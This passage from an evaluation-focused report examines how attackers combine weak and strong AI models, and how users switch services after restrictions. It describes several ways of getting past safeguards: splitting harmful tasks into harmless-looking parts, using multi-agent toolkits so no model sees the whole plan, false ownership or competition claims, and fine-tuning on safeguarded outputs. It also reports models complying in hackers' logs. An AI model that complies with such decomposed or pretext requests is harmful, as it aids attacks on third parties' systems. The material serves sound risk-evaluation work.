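(The last column is a recalculation. For GPT-5, the best single model is Qwen with the task divided, which reached 33.2%. A small model helped write some of the jailbreaks, but the strong model gave the answers.)

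Brown and colleagues use a different measure, misuse uplift, which is the combined success rate minus the weak model's rate. By that measure, Gemini gave the attacker an uplift of about 50 points, although it answered almost two-thirds of the questions correctly when asked directly. Uplift is a kind of marginal risk, because it measures what access to Gemini adds for someone who has only Qwen. Since it leaves out the strong model's own success rate, it can't establish that the two models achieve more together than Gemini does alone.

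The combination helped most with GPT-5, which was the hardest to jailbreak. GPT-5 answered only about 1% of the original questions but 48.3% of the harmless-looking parts. As developers make their models harder to jailbreak, combining models may become more attractive to attackers relative to jailbreaking. GPT-5's safeguards still limited the attack, because it refused about half of the parts.

The gain also depends heavily on the choice of weak model. When the researchers replaced Qwen2.5-7B with the larger Qwen2.5-72B, the pair with GPT-5 answered 78% of the questions correctly, but Qwen2.5-72B alone answered 68%, so the gain was only 10 points. With the newer Qwen3-235B, the pair and the Qwen model alone both scored 73%, so there was no gain. (Qwen3 had helped to select the questions, which probably inflates its score.) A stronger open-weight model made the attacker more successful but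 reduced GPT-5's contribution. Jones and colleagues expected the danger from combinations to grow as both kinds of model improve. They may be right about the combined success rate, but the gain can fall to zero once the open-weight model does just as well alone.

These results rest on only 50 questions, so each one is worth two percentage points, and the researchers used agreement between models in place of expert answers. They also chose questions that weak models get wrong and safe models refuse, where combining models has the most room to help. The gains are therefore likely to be larger than they would be for a typical harmful request. On 15 cybersecurity questions that the researchers made in the same way, the gains were smaller, partly because the strong models refused less often.

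### Scoring information that leaks a little at a time

A yes-or-no success test can't show how much each harmless answer contributed to an attack. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, ICLR 2025) proposes a score for how much closer a model's answers brought an attacker to a forbidden fact, rather than whether the model said something forbidden.

In their tests the attacker is a small language model facing a multiple-choice question with a known right answer. The evaluator records the probability that the attacker gives to the right answer before it consults the stronger model (p₀) and afterwards (p₁). The leakage is then

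leakage = p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀).

The logarithm measures how much the attacker's belief has grown relative to where it started. Alone, it would give the same score to a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% and a rise from 10% to 90%, since both are ninefold. Multiplying by p₁ corrects this. With natural logarithms, the first rise scores 0.02 and the second 1.98. The first score should be low because an attacker who is 0.9% sure of something has learned almost nothing useful.

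Because p₀ is what the attacker already believed, the score measures only what the stronger model added. A model that only repeats what the attacker knows scores zero, even if its answer sounds alarming.

Glukhov and colleagues tested this on 744 questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that safety filters had flagged as dangerous. The attackers gained more information by asking many innocuous questions than by using a standard jailbreaking method, and they set off the filters less often. But the questions came from a public set called WMDP, and Brown and colleagues found that strong models answer those questions when asked directly. In that case, dividing the question lowered accuracy. Glukhov and colleagues' experiment is therefore better evidence about filters than about models that refuse to answer.

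Developers can also use the score to limit total leakage. If no answer leaks more than ε on average, and the answers are independent given what the attacker already believes, then k answers leak at most kε. With ε = 0.02, for example, 50 independent answers could leak up to 1.0, which for a four-option question is most of the way from guessing to certainty. Related answers can leak more than kε.

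A developer could keep the total down by limiting what each user learns over time. But suppose a user sends ten of the 50 questions to each of five companies. Each company would see a possible leakage of only 0.2, while the user could still collect 1.0. A limit that works for one company's model therefore doesn't work for an option set unless companies share information about users. Such a limit would also hinder honest users, because much of the knowledge that helps an attacker is useful for legitimate work. Glukhov and colleagues prove a version of this trade-off mathematically.

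For now, the score is easier to use in research than in a release decision. It requires questions with known answers and an attacker model whose probabilities the evaluator can read, but most harmful projects involve many steps and have no single right answer.

### What hackers' prompt logs show

The laboratory tests show what attackers could do, and *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published on 4 August 2026, is one of the best sources on what some of them actually do. Cisco Talos, the security company Cisco's threat-research group, collected prompt logs and other files that hackers had left behind while using AI coding tools, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Unlike one AI company's report on the accounts it has banned, such files can show someone moving between different companies' models.

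Cisco Talos found that hackers got around safeguards by splitting risky work across several sessions and files. The most elaborate example was a toolkit called Hephaestus, which ran attacks without human help for several months and broke into systems mainly in Southeast Asia. It divided the work among more than a dozen AI agents with narrow roles, so no agent had the whole plan. Talos found little or no sign that the models objected.

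This is good evidence that attackers divide tasks in practice, but much weaker evidence that they gain from combining different models. An attacker can split work across many sessions or agents that all use the same model, which matches the second control in the experiments above (one model, task divided). If the attack succeeds, it shows that the model's safeguards check each request separately, a weakness that a single-model evaluation could find.

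The logs contain a clear case of switching. A Spanish-speaking hacker looking for weaknesses in Telegram apps met resistance from one model, then moved to an uncensored model and got the results they wanted. The second model seems to have replaced the first rather than complemented it. Showing that the two were complementary would require evidence that the hacker needed work from both.

The logs also can't show how common any of this is. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers exposed the material by accident, so more careful hackers are probably underrepresented. The hackers also had little need for complicated methods. Often they just claimed to own the system they were attacking, or said the work was part of a hacking competition, and the model complied. If models stop accepting such claims, more attackers may try combining models, but the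 logs can't confirm that.

### Running the test on a current model

An evaluator testing a new model must first choose its partners from the option set. Ten models form 45 pairs, or 90 if either model can take either role, which is too many to test thoroughly. For a model with strong safeguards, such as Claude Fable 5.2, sensible partners include the best open-weight models that the user group can run, such as GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 for a skilled team. The evaluator should remove an open-weight partner's refusals before testing, because otherwise the partner will look less useful alone than it is, and the gain from combining the models will look too large. For example, Llama 3.1 405B alone answered 34% of Brown and colleagues' questions, partly because it refused some, and 71% with GPT-5.

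Evaluators should not choose partners only by how much harm they can do alone. In the programming experiment, Mixtral was the most successful of the weaker models when each worked alone, and Llama 2 70B was far behind it. But Llama did better than Mixtral when paired with Opus. A small first round that tries more partners on a few dozen tasks would help to catch such cases. The evaluator should then retest the most successful pairs on new tasks, in case their first results were due to luck.

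The evaluator should also run each model alone under both controls, with the same number of requests, the same tools and as much time as the pair had. If the strong model is easy to jailbreak, the evaluator should include that result too. Running the weaker model alone takes fairly few resources, and it would have shown how much Fable 5.1 contributed to the attack that outside testers built with a second model's help.

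Both the combined success rate and the gain are worth publishing, because one pair of models can have a higher success rate but a smaller gain than another. A pair that succeeds 73% of the time with no gain is more dangerous than one that succeeds 43% of the time with a gain of 39 points, but restricting the strong model in the first pair would achieve little. Restricting it in the second might achieve a lot if no other strong model could take its place.

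These test results go out of date quickly. Each new model can be paired with every model already in the option set, so one company's release can change the risk from another company's unchanged model. Models can also be combined through training. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that training an open-weight model on a leading model's harmless answers closed about 39% of the gap between them on hazardous chemistry tasks, and 71% of that same gap when a newer model supplied the answers. Evaluators should repeat the test when either a leading closed model or a strong open-weight model comes out. They can keep the same tasks for comparison, but they need to add harder ones once the best open-weight model can do most of the old ones alone.

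## Estimating what a restriction achieves when some users switch

Tests of models, alone or in pairs, show what people could do with each option. To estimate what a restriction achieves, an evaluator also needs to know which options people switch to once the restriction takes effect, and how many people give up.

### The net effect and the break-even share

Let N be the number of people who use a model for some kind of harm, and r the expected harm that each of them causes with it. Before the restriction they cause Nr in total. Afterwards a share s of them, the switching share, moves to a substitute, where each person causes harm q. The remaining (1 − s)N people stay or give up, and cause r′ each, which is zero if the model now refuses everything. Subtracting the old total from the new one gives

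change in harm = N[(1 − s)r′ + sq − r].

A negative result means less harm. The formula omits people who were already using other models, on the assumption that they carry on as before.

The restriction breaks even when the change is zero, which happens at

s = (r − r′) / (q − r′),

or simply r/q if the model refuses everything. If q is no larger than r, the restriction can't increase harm however many people move.

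In the earlier example, models A, B and C succeed on 1.8%, 6% and 18% of harmful requests. If 100 harm-seeking users make one request each, 70 to A, 25 to B and 5 to C, the expected number of harmful outcomes is 3.66. If A then refuses everything and nobody switches, that number falls to 2.40. But if half of A's users switch to C, those 35 people add 6.30 expected outcomes and the total rises to 8.70, more than twice the original number.

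| Where A's leavers go | Harm per mover (q) | Total if half of A's users move | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to B | 0.06 | 4.50 | 30% |
| To B and C in proportion to current use | 0.08 | 5.20 | 22.5% |
| Equally to B and C | 0.12 | 6.60 | 15% |
| All to C | 0.18 | 8.70 | 10% |

Switching reduces the benefit even when it stays below the break-even share. If 5% of A's users move to C, half the break-even share, the restriction achieves only half the reduction it would have if no one switched.

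A milder restriction could be safer or less safe than refusing everything. If A only halves its compliance rate, r′ is 0.009 and the break-even share for moves to C drops from 10% to about 5%, but fewer people would presumably leave a model that still sometimes helps.

All of this assumes that every success is equally harmful, which is a big assumption when A is much more capable than C. Suppose a success with A does ten times the harm of a success with C, perhaps because A's exploits work against better-defended targets. Then r equals q and the break-even share is 100%. Even if all of A's users moved to C, harm would only return to its old level, so the restriction could not increase it. The case for restricting A therefore depends at least as much on how severe each model's successes are as on how many people switch, and severity is probably harder to measure.

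The value of q should also reflect the users who switch. They are probably more persistent than average and may succeed with C more often than its test results suggest.

### Delay, deterrence, monitoring and honest users

The example assumes that people switch instantly. If A's users each made requests throughout the year and took three months on average to find C and learn to use it, the harm they did with C in the first year would be a quarter lower, and the break-even share would rise from 10% to about 13%. The delay may prevent more harm than that if it gives defenders time to fix the flaws attackers wanted to exploit.

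A restriction can also deter people it doesn't directly affect, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. If a tenth of B's and C's existing harm-seeking users gave up after hearing about A's new policy, the break-even share would rise to about 12%. But people could just as easily learn from the same news that C exists.

Losing the ability to monitor users has the opposite effect. Suppose A's developer had been stopping a third of successful users before they did any damage, which nobody can do when users run a private copy of C. A was then causing less harm than its success rate implied, and the break-even share is about 7%.

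The formula also leaves out legitimate users. A rule that prevents one or two harmful outcomes might refuse thousands of harmless requests. Some of the people refused will also take ordinary questions to a less reliable model, as in the earlier health example. An evaluator could run the same calculation for the resulting accidents, but it's better to report lost usefulness separately, because there is no agreed way to weigh it against prevented break-ins.

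### What to count as switching

Economists use a closely related measure, the diversion ratio. *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios* (Conlon and Mortimer, 2021) defines it as the fraction of people leaving a product after a price rise who switch to one particular substitute. The rest switch to other substitutes or choose the "outside option" of buying nothing. If 40 of A's 70 users leave and 12 of them go to C, the diversion ratio to C is 30%. But the switching share counts all 70 affected users, so those 12 people add only 17 percentage points to it. Using an unadjusted diversion ratio in the net-effect formula therefore overstates switching, unless every user leaves.

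The ratio also depends on why people leave, because those who leave over a small change differ from users as a whole. Using car sales data, Conlon and Mortimer found that second choices, which show what buyers would do if a car disappeared, understated movement to the outside option (buying none of the cars) by around 30% compared with small price rises. If AI users behave like car buyers, an estimate based on removing a model completely would exaggerate how many people switch to another model after a slightly stricter refusal policy.

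Counting people can give a different answer from counting requests. *The Diversion Story* (2014) distinguishes the share of lost customers that a rival picks up from the share of lost sales, and argues that only the share of sales connects one firm's lost profit to the other's gain. A similar distinction applies to harm. If half the users who leave A move to C, but each makes three times as many requests there because C is so often wrong, then C picks up 50% of the people A lost and 150% of the requests. Evaluators can use either count as long as q uses the same unit.

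Measuring where leavers go is safer than assuming that they spread over the other models in proportion to current use. *Estimating diversion ratios in hospital mergers*, a UK paper on how patients choose hospitals, warns that inferring diversion purely from past market shares may be misleading. For A, B and C, the proportional assumption gives a break-even share of 22.5%, but refused users probably favour permissive models such as C, so the true figure could be much closer to 10%.

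An assistant's overall market share is also a poor guide to its share of a particular task. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants and found that Claude was the main assistant for 7% of them but accounted for 33% of coding tasks.

### Comparing counts before and after

The most direct way to estimate switching is to count harmful uses of each model before and after the restriction, and do the same for a group that the restriction doesn't affect. Here are invented monthly figures for people seeking help with exploits, after model A starts refusing all such requests in one country.

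| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, restricted | 1,000 | 400 |
| Model C, the likely substitute | 200 | 500 |
| Comparison: users in a country without the restriction | 1,000 | 1,100 |

The comparison group grew by 10%, so without the restriction, A would probably have had 1,100 people and C 220. Relative to that trend, A lost 700 people and C gained 280, or 40% of A's loss. Without this adjustment, A lost 600 and C gained 300, which makes it look as if half of the leavers moved to C.

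Criminologists do this calculation with the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ), which comes from Bowers and Johnson's *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention* (2003). They developed it to check whether crime had moved from a policed area into the zone around it. Write R for the count in the target area, D for the surrounding zone and K for the comparison area, with 0 for before and 1 for after. The formula, as given in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion*, is then

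WDQ = (D₁/K₁ − D₀/K₀) / (R₁/K₁ − R₀/K₀).

The invented figures give −0.40. A value between 0 and −1 means displacement cancelled part of the gain, and a value below −1 means it outweighed the gain. A positive value means the surrounding zone improved as well. The quotient only makes sense if the target area improved. If misuse of A hasn't fallen, a rise on C needs some other explanation.

Police count crimes, but an AI evaluator will often have to count people or requests, which can reverse the conclusion. Refusing all 1,100 harm-seeking users that A would have had prevents about 20 harmful outcomes, while the 280 who moved to C produce about 50. The restriction therefore increases harm, even though a WDQ of −0.40 would be read as a success with some displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing calls displacement that makes matters worse "malign." About 25% of the users switched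 (280 of 1,100), well above the break-even point of 10%.

In policing, displacement is usually incomplete. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* describes a review of 102 evaluations of crime prevention projects. Displacement appeared in 26% of the 572 checks for it, and diffusion of benefits, a fall in crime beyond the project's target, appeared in 27%. In 13 studies that allowed a comparison, less crime tended to move elsewhere than was prevented. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) likewise called displacement "far from inevitable" after a meta-analysis of policing focused on particular places.

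The 26% figure is the proportion of checks that found any displacement. It doesn't measure how much crime moved, so it shouldn't be used as the switching share for an AI model. Burglars also tend to avoid unfamiliar streets, while opening a second chatbot takes a minute and carries little risk. But the reasons for incomplete displacement in the policing research still seem relevant. Casual offenders often give up when an easy opportunity disappears, and highly motivated ones are more likely to find another. For AI, this suggests a low switching share among curious teenagers and a high one among professional criminals, so the two groups need separate estimates.

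The comparison group is the weak point of before-and-after studies. If 100 of A's users reached the other country's service through a VPN, which hides where a person is, the comparison count would rise to 1,200 and the WDQ would shrink to about −0.33, even though 380 of the 700 leavers (54%) would have moved. The result also depends on what is counted as the substitute. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement*, displaced crime can go unnoticed if the surrounding zone is too large. Similarly, an extra 280 people would be noticeable among those sending exploit requests to C, but not in the total traffic of a service with millions of users.

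Studies without a comparison group need stronger assumptions. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) looked at daily usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives apps access to hundreds of models, around the launch of three new models. Usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell as usage of Claude 3.7 Sonnet grew, but usage of rivals such as DeepSeek and GPT-4o did not obviously change. When Gemini 2.0 Flash launched, none of the comparable models lost usage.

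These patterns can be read as substitution only if nothing else affected demand at the time and the launch didn't draw people to OpenRouter or away from it. Neither is certain, since OpenRouter's traffic grew from around 50 billion to over 250 billion tokens a day in three months. Growth that large could easily hide people moving from one model to another. Fradkin's evidence also comes from launches, and people who try an attractive new model may behave quite differently from people whose usual model has just refused them.

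### Following the same people across services

Totals can't show whether the people who left A are the same people who started using C. A panel can, because its members agree to let researchers record which services they use. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) used browsing records of this kind to study how people's web searching changes when they start using AI models. Because people start at different times, those who haven't yet started can serve as the comparison group. But people who choose to start early may already have been changing their habits, which would bias the comparison.

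A staggered release can partly solve this problem. Shi, Zhu and Gu used the fact that OpenAI gave different tiers of users access to ChatGPT Search on different dates. They followed more than 45,000 American households and found that access cut ordinary search queries by 9.4% on average, but by 17.0% after twenty weeks (PPC Land, *Wider ChatGPT Search access cuts traditional search 9.4%, study finds*). A short study can therefore miss a lot of switching. If 6% of A's users had moved to C in an early estimate, and that share later grew in the same proportion, it would reach about 11%. An evaluator who had stopped early wouldn't know that the restriction had gone from helping to doing harm.

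Panels probably understate switching by people with harmful aims. Shi, Zhu and Gu's data covered only desktop browsing, so a similar study of AI misuse would miss phone apps and models on private servers. Someone planning a crime is also unlikely to install tracking software, or to leave it on at the crucial moment. Panels may also include too few such people to study. If one household in 10,000 wanted help with an exploit, a panel of 45,000 households would contain four or five. Panels are much better suited to studying accidents. For example, they could help show where people take health questions after their usual assistant stops answering.

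### Asking people what they would do

Surveys are cheap and can cover services that leave no records. To assess shop mergers, Britain's competition authority asks customers what they would do if a store closed. Conlon and Mortimer explain that the authority would prefer to ask about a price rise, but so few customers would switch that the estimate would be unreliable.

The AI equivalent is to ask users where they would go if their assistant refused or disappeared. Zou asked survey respondents which platform they turn to when their main one is unavailable, but the paper gives no figures for their answers. Many respondents were well placed to switch, since four in five had tried a second assistant and about 43% used different ones for different tasks. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), only 17.6% of 170 active users relied on a single platform, which suggests that using several is far more common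 than Zou's 43%. Differences in the questions and samples probably explain much of the gap. Zou counted people as using several only if they named different main assistants for different kinds of task, while the smaller survey's count included every platform a person used.

Neither figure measures the switching share. Having a second assistant makes switching easy, but some people who have one may already take their harmful requests to it. If so, restricting the first assistant adds nothing to the harm on the second. People are also bad at predicting what they would do, and those with criminal plans have good reason to lie. A survey of ordinary users could overstate switching among people who would lose interest after one refusal, and understate it among the small group who matter most for misuse.

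### Refusing requests in an experiment

An experiment can remove an option and record what people do instead, which avoids having to guess. The closest examples come from social media. In *Measuring Substitution Patterns in the Attention Economy*, Aridor (2025) installed software on participants' Android phones that blocked either Instagram or YouTube, then recorded how they spent their time. Participants switched to several kinds of app and, substantially, to activities away from their devices. A study of only rival social networks would have missed both kinds of switching. An earlier version, *Drivers of Digital Attention* (Aridor, 2022), also followed participants after the block ended and accounted for habit, since people may keep using a substitute after they no longer need it.

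For AI, researchers could give participants a task and randomly assign them to an assistant that helps or one that refuses. Participants who are refused could rephrase the request, open another assistant, search the web or stop. Comparing the groups would show how much the refusal changed what people did and how many finished the task. For ethical reasons, the task would have to be a harmless stand-in, such as attacking a practice system that the researchers own.

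The design of such an experiment can bias the switching share in either direction. Listing alternatives on the screen inflates it by showing people options they might never have found, and paying them to finish the task inflates it by making them more persistent. But participants have much less at stake than a criminal who expects to make money, so they may give up sooner. Researchers could randomise whether the list appears to see how much of the switching depends on the list.

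The sample also has to be large enough to show whether the restriction helps. If 20 out of 200 refused participants move to C, the switching share is 10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 14%. That interval includes the break-even share for A, so 200 participants are too few. Narrowing it to 8% to 12% would take almost 900.

### Signs that an estimate is wrong

If use of the substitute started to rise before the restriction, or if harmless questions rose there just as fast, the substitute was probably growing anyway. A new version or a price cut in the same week could also explain the rise. If substitutes gain more people than the restricted model lost, that suggests another cause too. A gain in requests that exceeds the loss is less surprising, because people may need more attempts with a weaker model.

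An estimate isn't ready to use if it keeps rising as the study gets longer or if it changes a lot when the evaluator picks a different comparison group.

The hardest error to spot is overlooking users who switch to models where nobody measures misuse. Misuse of A falls and no other service shows an increase, so the restriction appears to have worked perfectly. If the number of real attacks stays the same, people may have moved to open-weight models on their own machines, or A's users may never have been behind many attacks. Interviews or seized computers might help distinguish these explanations.

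When methods disagree, averaging their results doesn't help much. It is more useful to check whether the break-even share lies between the estimates. Suppose a panel gives a switching share of 5% and a survey gives 30%. If the break-even share is 60%, the restriction reduces harm on either estimate. If it is 10%, the estimates fall on opposite sides of it, and nobody can yet say whether the restriction reduces harm.

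## What users did after real restrictions

Several real restrictions on AI models and related services provide evidence about what people do when they lose access, but none gives a switching share for harmful requests. Most of the data concern ordinary users, and only one study measured harmful material in the places people might have gone.

| Case | Data | Comparison group | Harm or usage |
|---|---|---|---|
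| Italy's ban on ChatGPT, April 2023 | Coding activity, searches for ways round the ban | People in other EU countries | Usage |
| Closure of the MrDeepfakes site, May 2025 | Posts and requests on three other sites | Other boards on the same sites | Harmful content |
| Character.AI's limits for minors, November 2025 | Anecdotes | None | Neither |
| Boycott of ChatGPT, February and March 2026 | App downloads, uninstalls and daily users | None | Usage |
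| Withdrawal of Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Company statement, press and legal accounts | None | Neither |
| China's rules on AI companions, July 2026 | Discussions on a social network | None | Neither |

### Getting round Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI responded. The ban was useful to researchers because it came suddenly and applied in only one country.

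Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain, from Monday to Thursday in the weeks before and after Italy's ChatGPT ban began. Users in Italy could still use GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code, during the ban.

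The ban did not significantly change the share of Italian users who produced something on a given day. The estimate was a rise of 0.6 percentage points from a base of about 23%, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.9 to +2.1 points. Among people with newer accounts, output was about 10% more likely in the first two working days. Kreitmeir and Raschky treat these people as less experienced and suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing them down. But the share of users who closed an issue, such as a bug report, fell by about a third.

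The first version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), had a much more dramatic result. It reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days. That figure is for software releases by people who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. Their chance of releasing something on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from a base of about 2.4%. Broader measures of output showed no significant fall even then, and the 2024 version replaces this one.

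Both versions also measure signs that people were getting round the ban, using other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without it. On the first working day, searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale, then faded over the next three days. (The scale is relative to other searches in the same country and period, so it doesn't show what share of Italians looked for a VPN.) Use of Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points to a network that hides a user's location, rose by about 9% over the week. Use of Tor's ordinary entry points, which are easier to block, hardly changed. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the ban, found that VPN searches returned to their old level once Italy lifted it, which makes it less likely that the rise was a coincidence.

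These figures measure evasion, where people keep using the restricted model instead of switching to another. This matters a lot for harm because someone who reaches ChatGPT through a VPN still faces ChatGPT's safeguards. In the earlier example with models A, B and C, suppose half of A's 70 users evaded a complete ban and the other half gave up. The expected number of harmful outcomes would fall from 3.66 to 3.03. If the users who evaded the ban switched to C instead, it would rise to 8.70. Evasion makes a restriction less effective, but it can't increase harm unless the evaders also escape some protection they had before.

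Evasion also makes a ban's effects harder to measure. Suppose losing ChatGPT would cut a programmer's output by 10%, but 40% of Italian users kept access through a VPN. A study that compared all Italian users with all French ones would find a drop of only 6%. Kreitmeir and Raschky therefore describe their estimates as a lower bound. They don't know how many people in their sample used a VPN, and they didn't count how many moved to another chatbot.

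### Leaving or keeping an AI companion

Character.AI lets people chat with millions of AI characters that other users have made. Since 25 November 2025, users under 18 haven't been able to have open-ended conversations with the characters, though they can still make videos and stories, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator.

The evidence on what those users did next is anecdotal. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) says that young people can easily sign up with a false age and that some still get in, and points to how much they post about the service on TikTok. Such posts can't show how many teenagers lied about their age, moved to another app or stopped. Unlike someone using a VPN in Italy, a teenager who claims to be an adult may lose protections they had before, such as the two-hour daily limit for teenagers.

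Some of the users quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) supported limits on sexual content but objected to losing emotional support as well. They wanted time to adjust and suggestions for what to use instead. A study that counted only how many teenagers left would not measure this loss.

Later usage figures for Character.AI may not help much either. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) reports that the service's owner filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, so any later drop in use may have nothing to do with the age limits.

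China's restrictions were much broader. Five state agencies issued rules on 10 April 2026 that took effect on 15 July. The rules forbid companies from encouraging emotional dependence on AI companions or offering minors a virtual partner or relative. Stanciuc (2026), in *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight*, reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent pulled their companion apps. Other services made changes and stayed open.

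*When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied users' reactions in 89 posts and about 3,400 comments and replies on RedNote, a Chinese social network, from April to August. Some users kept their old accounts, hoping the companion would come back. Others copied character descriptions, chat histories and voice recordings to another service, or rebuilt the companion by connecting directly to a company's model or running one on their own computer. Some stopped putting effort into the relationship.

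Even users who moved everything often felt the result was a different companion. They wanted to continue a particular relationship, so a similar chatbot was often a poor substitute. The nearest substitutes were subject to the same rules, so a user who moved to another Chinese service could lose the companion again. These problems don't arise for someone who switches chatbots because one refused to help write phishing emails.

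Yuan and colleagues did not try to estimate how common each response was, and their sample couldn't support such an estimate. People who quietly gave up were less likely to post about it. In addition, 14 of the 34 posts selected from after the shutdown had disappeared before the researchers could collect the discussions, compared with 10 of the 56 from before it. The missing posts from after the shutdown are the ones most likely to have described where people ended up.

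The study also can't show whether the rules reduced emotional dependence. A companion on someone's own computer has no provider to notice a crisis or enforce an age limit. If the most attached users were also the most willing to set one up, the rules may have had the least effect on the people they were mainly meant to protect, but nobody has measured this.

Yuan and colleagues also mention #Keep4o, a campaign by users who were attached to OpenAI's GPT-4o. It is evidence that people objected to losing the model, but it doesn't show which model they used afterwards.

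### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Several features of the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 make switching hard to measure. Otherwise, the case seems well suited to studying displacement, because one of the most capable public models disappeared for everyone within hours and returned less than three weeks later.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, it received a US government order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company could comply only by disabling both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known US use of export controls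 on a specific frontier model. Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026) reports that the government then lifted the controls and access began to return on 1 July.

None of these accounts gives the number of users who moved to each model. The best clue is an error message that, according to AI Central's newsletter *Grounded*, software received when it tried to reach Fable 5 on the evening of the withdrawal. The message pointed to Opus 4.8. Business customers who followed that advice would have stayed with Anthropic and moved to a less capable model. But the message doesn't show how many did so, and customers who already had accounts with several companies could just as easily have switched to another company's model.

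Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so there was no normal level of use to compare with. People try new models out of curiosity, and some would have gone back to their old one within a week anyway. Anthropic also withdrew the model worldwide, which left no unaffected country for comparison. On 16 June, four days into the withdrawal, Z.ai released GLM-5.2. If use of GLM-5.2 rose that month, it could have been because Fable 5 was gone or because GLM-5.2 was new.

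The return of Fable 5 allows a second check. If its former users had moved to Opus 4.8 or a competitor only because they had to, use of those models should have dropped in July, as VPN searches in Italy did. The marketplace OpenRouter could identify customers who used Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June and check which models they used during the gap and afterwards. Customers who hadn't tried Fable 5 could serve as a rough comparison group, although early adopters probably switch models more than other people.

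The dispute over the order was also partly about whether other models could substitute for Fable 5. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. It reviewed a demonstration that used the bypass to find a few minor, known software flaws, and said that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did almost nothing to keep attackers from finding those flaws.

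That argument applies only to what the demonstration showed. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in getting its model back, and Fable 5 may have been able to find much harder flaws than its substitutes could. The government's letter gave no details, so outsiders can't tell whether the government had evidence of that ability.

### The boycott of ChatGPT

In late February 2026, many people deleted ChatGPT to protest OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, which Fortune's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (2026) puts at $200 million. They were not reacting to a safety restriction, since ChatGPT still answered the same requests as before, but their departure is useful evidence of how easily ordinary users can move when they have a reason to.

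*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), published by the app-data company Sensor Tower, reports that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% in one day on Saturday 28 February. Downloads of Claude, whose developer had declined to work with the Pentagon, rose by 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday. On 2 March, Claude's daily US downloads exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time.

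A 295% rise means that almost four times as many people uninstalled the app as on the day before, but Lee doesn't say how many people did. If 1 user in 1,000 deletes ChatGPT on an ordinary day, about 4 in 1,000 did so that Saturday. ChatGPT had only 2% fewer daily users in the US than in the previous week.

Similarly, Claude's growth looks large because its audience was small to begin with. Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's, so if 1% of ChatGPT's users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60%. Part of the growth also started too early to be a reaction to OpenAI's deal, because Claude's downloads jumped on the Friday, after news of Anthropic's refusal, and OpenAI didn't announce its deal until the Saturday.

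Monthly figures give a better idea of how much of the change lasted. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a series of reports from another app-data company, tracks daily US users of seven chatbot apps. The table combines figures from three of these reports.

| Share of daily users | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 45.3% | 42% | 38.7% | 38.1% |
| Claude | 1.5% | About 4% | 10% | 13.1% |
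| Gemini | About 25% | About 25% | About 25% | About 25% |

ChatGPT's share fell by about 3.3 percentage points between January and February, before the boycott could have had much effect, and by about the same amount between February and March. It had been falling since at least August 2025, when it was 57%, and it is hard to see any break in the trend after the boycott.

The number of people who moved from ChatGPT to Claude was probably also smaller than Claude's growth suggests. Apptopia reports that total daily users across the apps grew 5% in March. For every 100 daily users in February, ChatGPT therefore went from 42 to about 40.6, and Claude from 4 to about 10.5. Claude gained more than four times as many users as ChatGPT lost. Apps such as Grok also lost some, but many of Claude's new users must have been new to these apps or added Claude without dropping another.

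These are net figures, so the underlying movements could be larger. ChatGPT may have lost many users to Claude while gaining others, and its downloads rose by 8% in March. Only panel data could distinguish people who switched from people who started using both.

It's also unclear how long the effect lasted. Apptopia found that Claude's share of app users kept growing in April. But Statcounter, a web-traffic company that tracks the visitors chatbots send to other websites, found that Claude's share fell from 2.91% in March to 2.66% in April, according to TechRadar's *New figures claim ChatGPT usage at all time low* (2026). Both could be right, because people can use an app every day without clicking on links.

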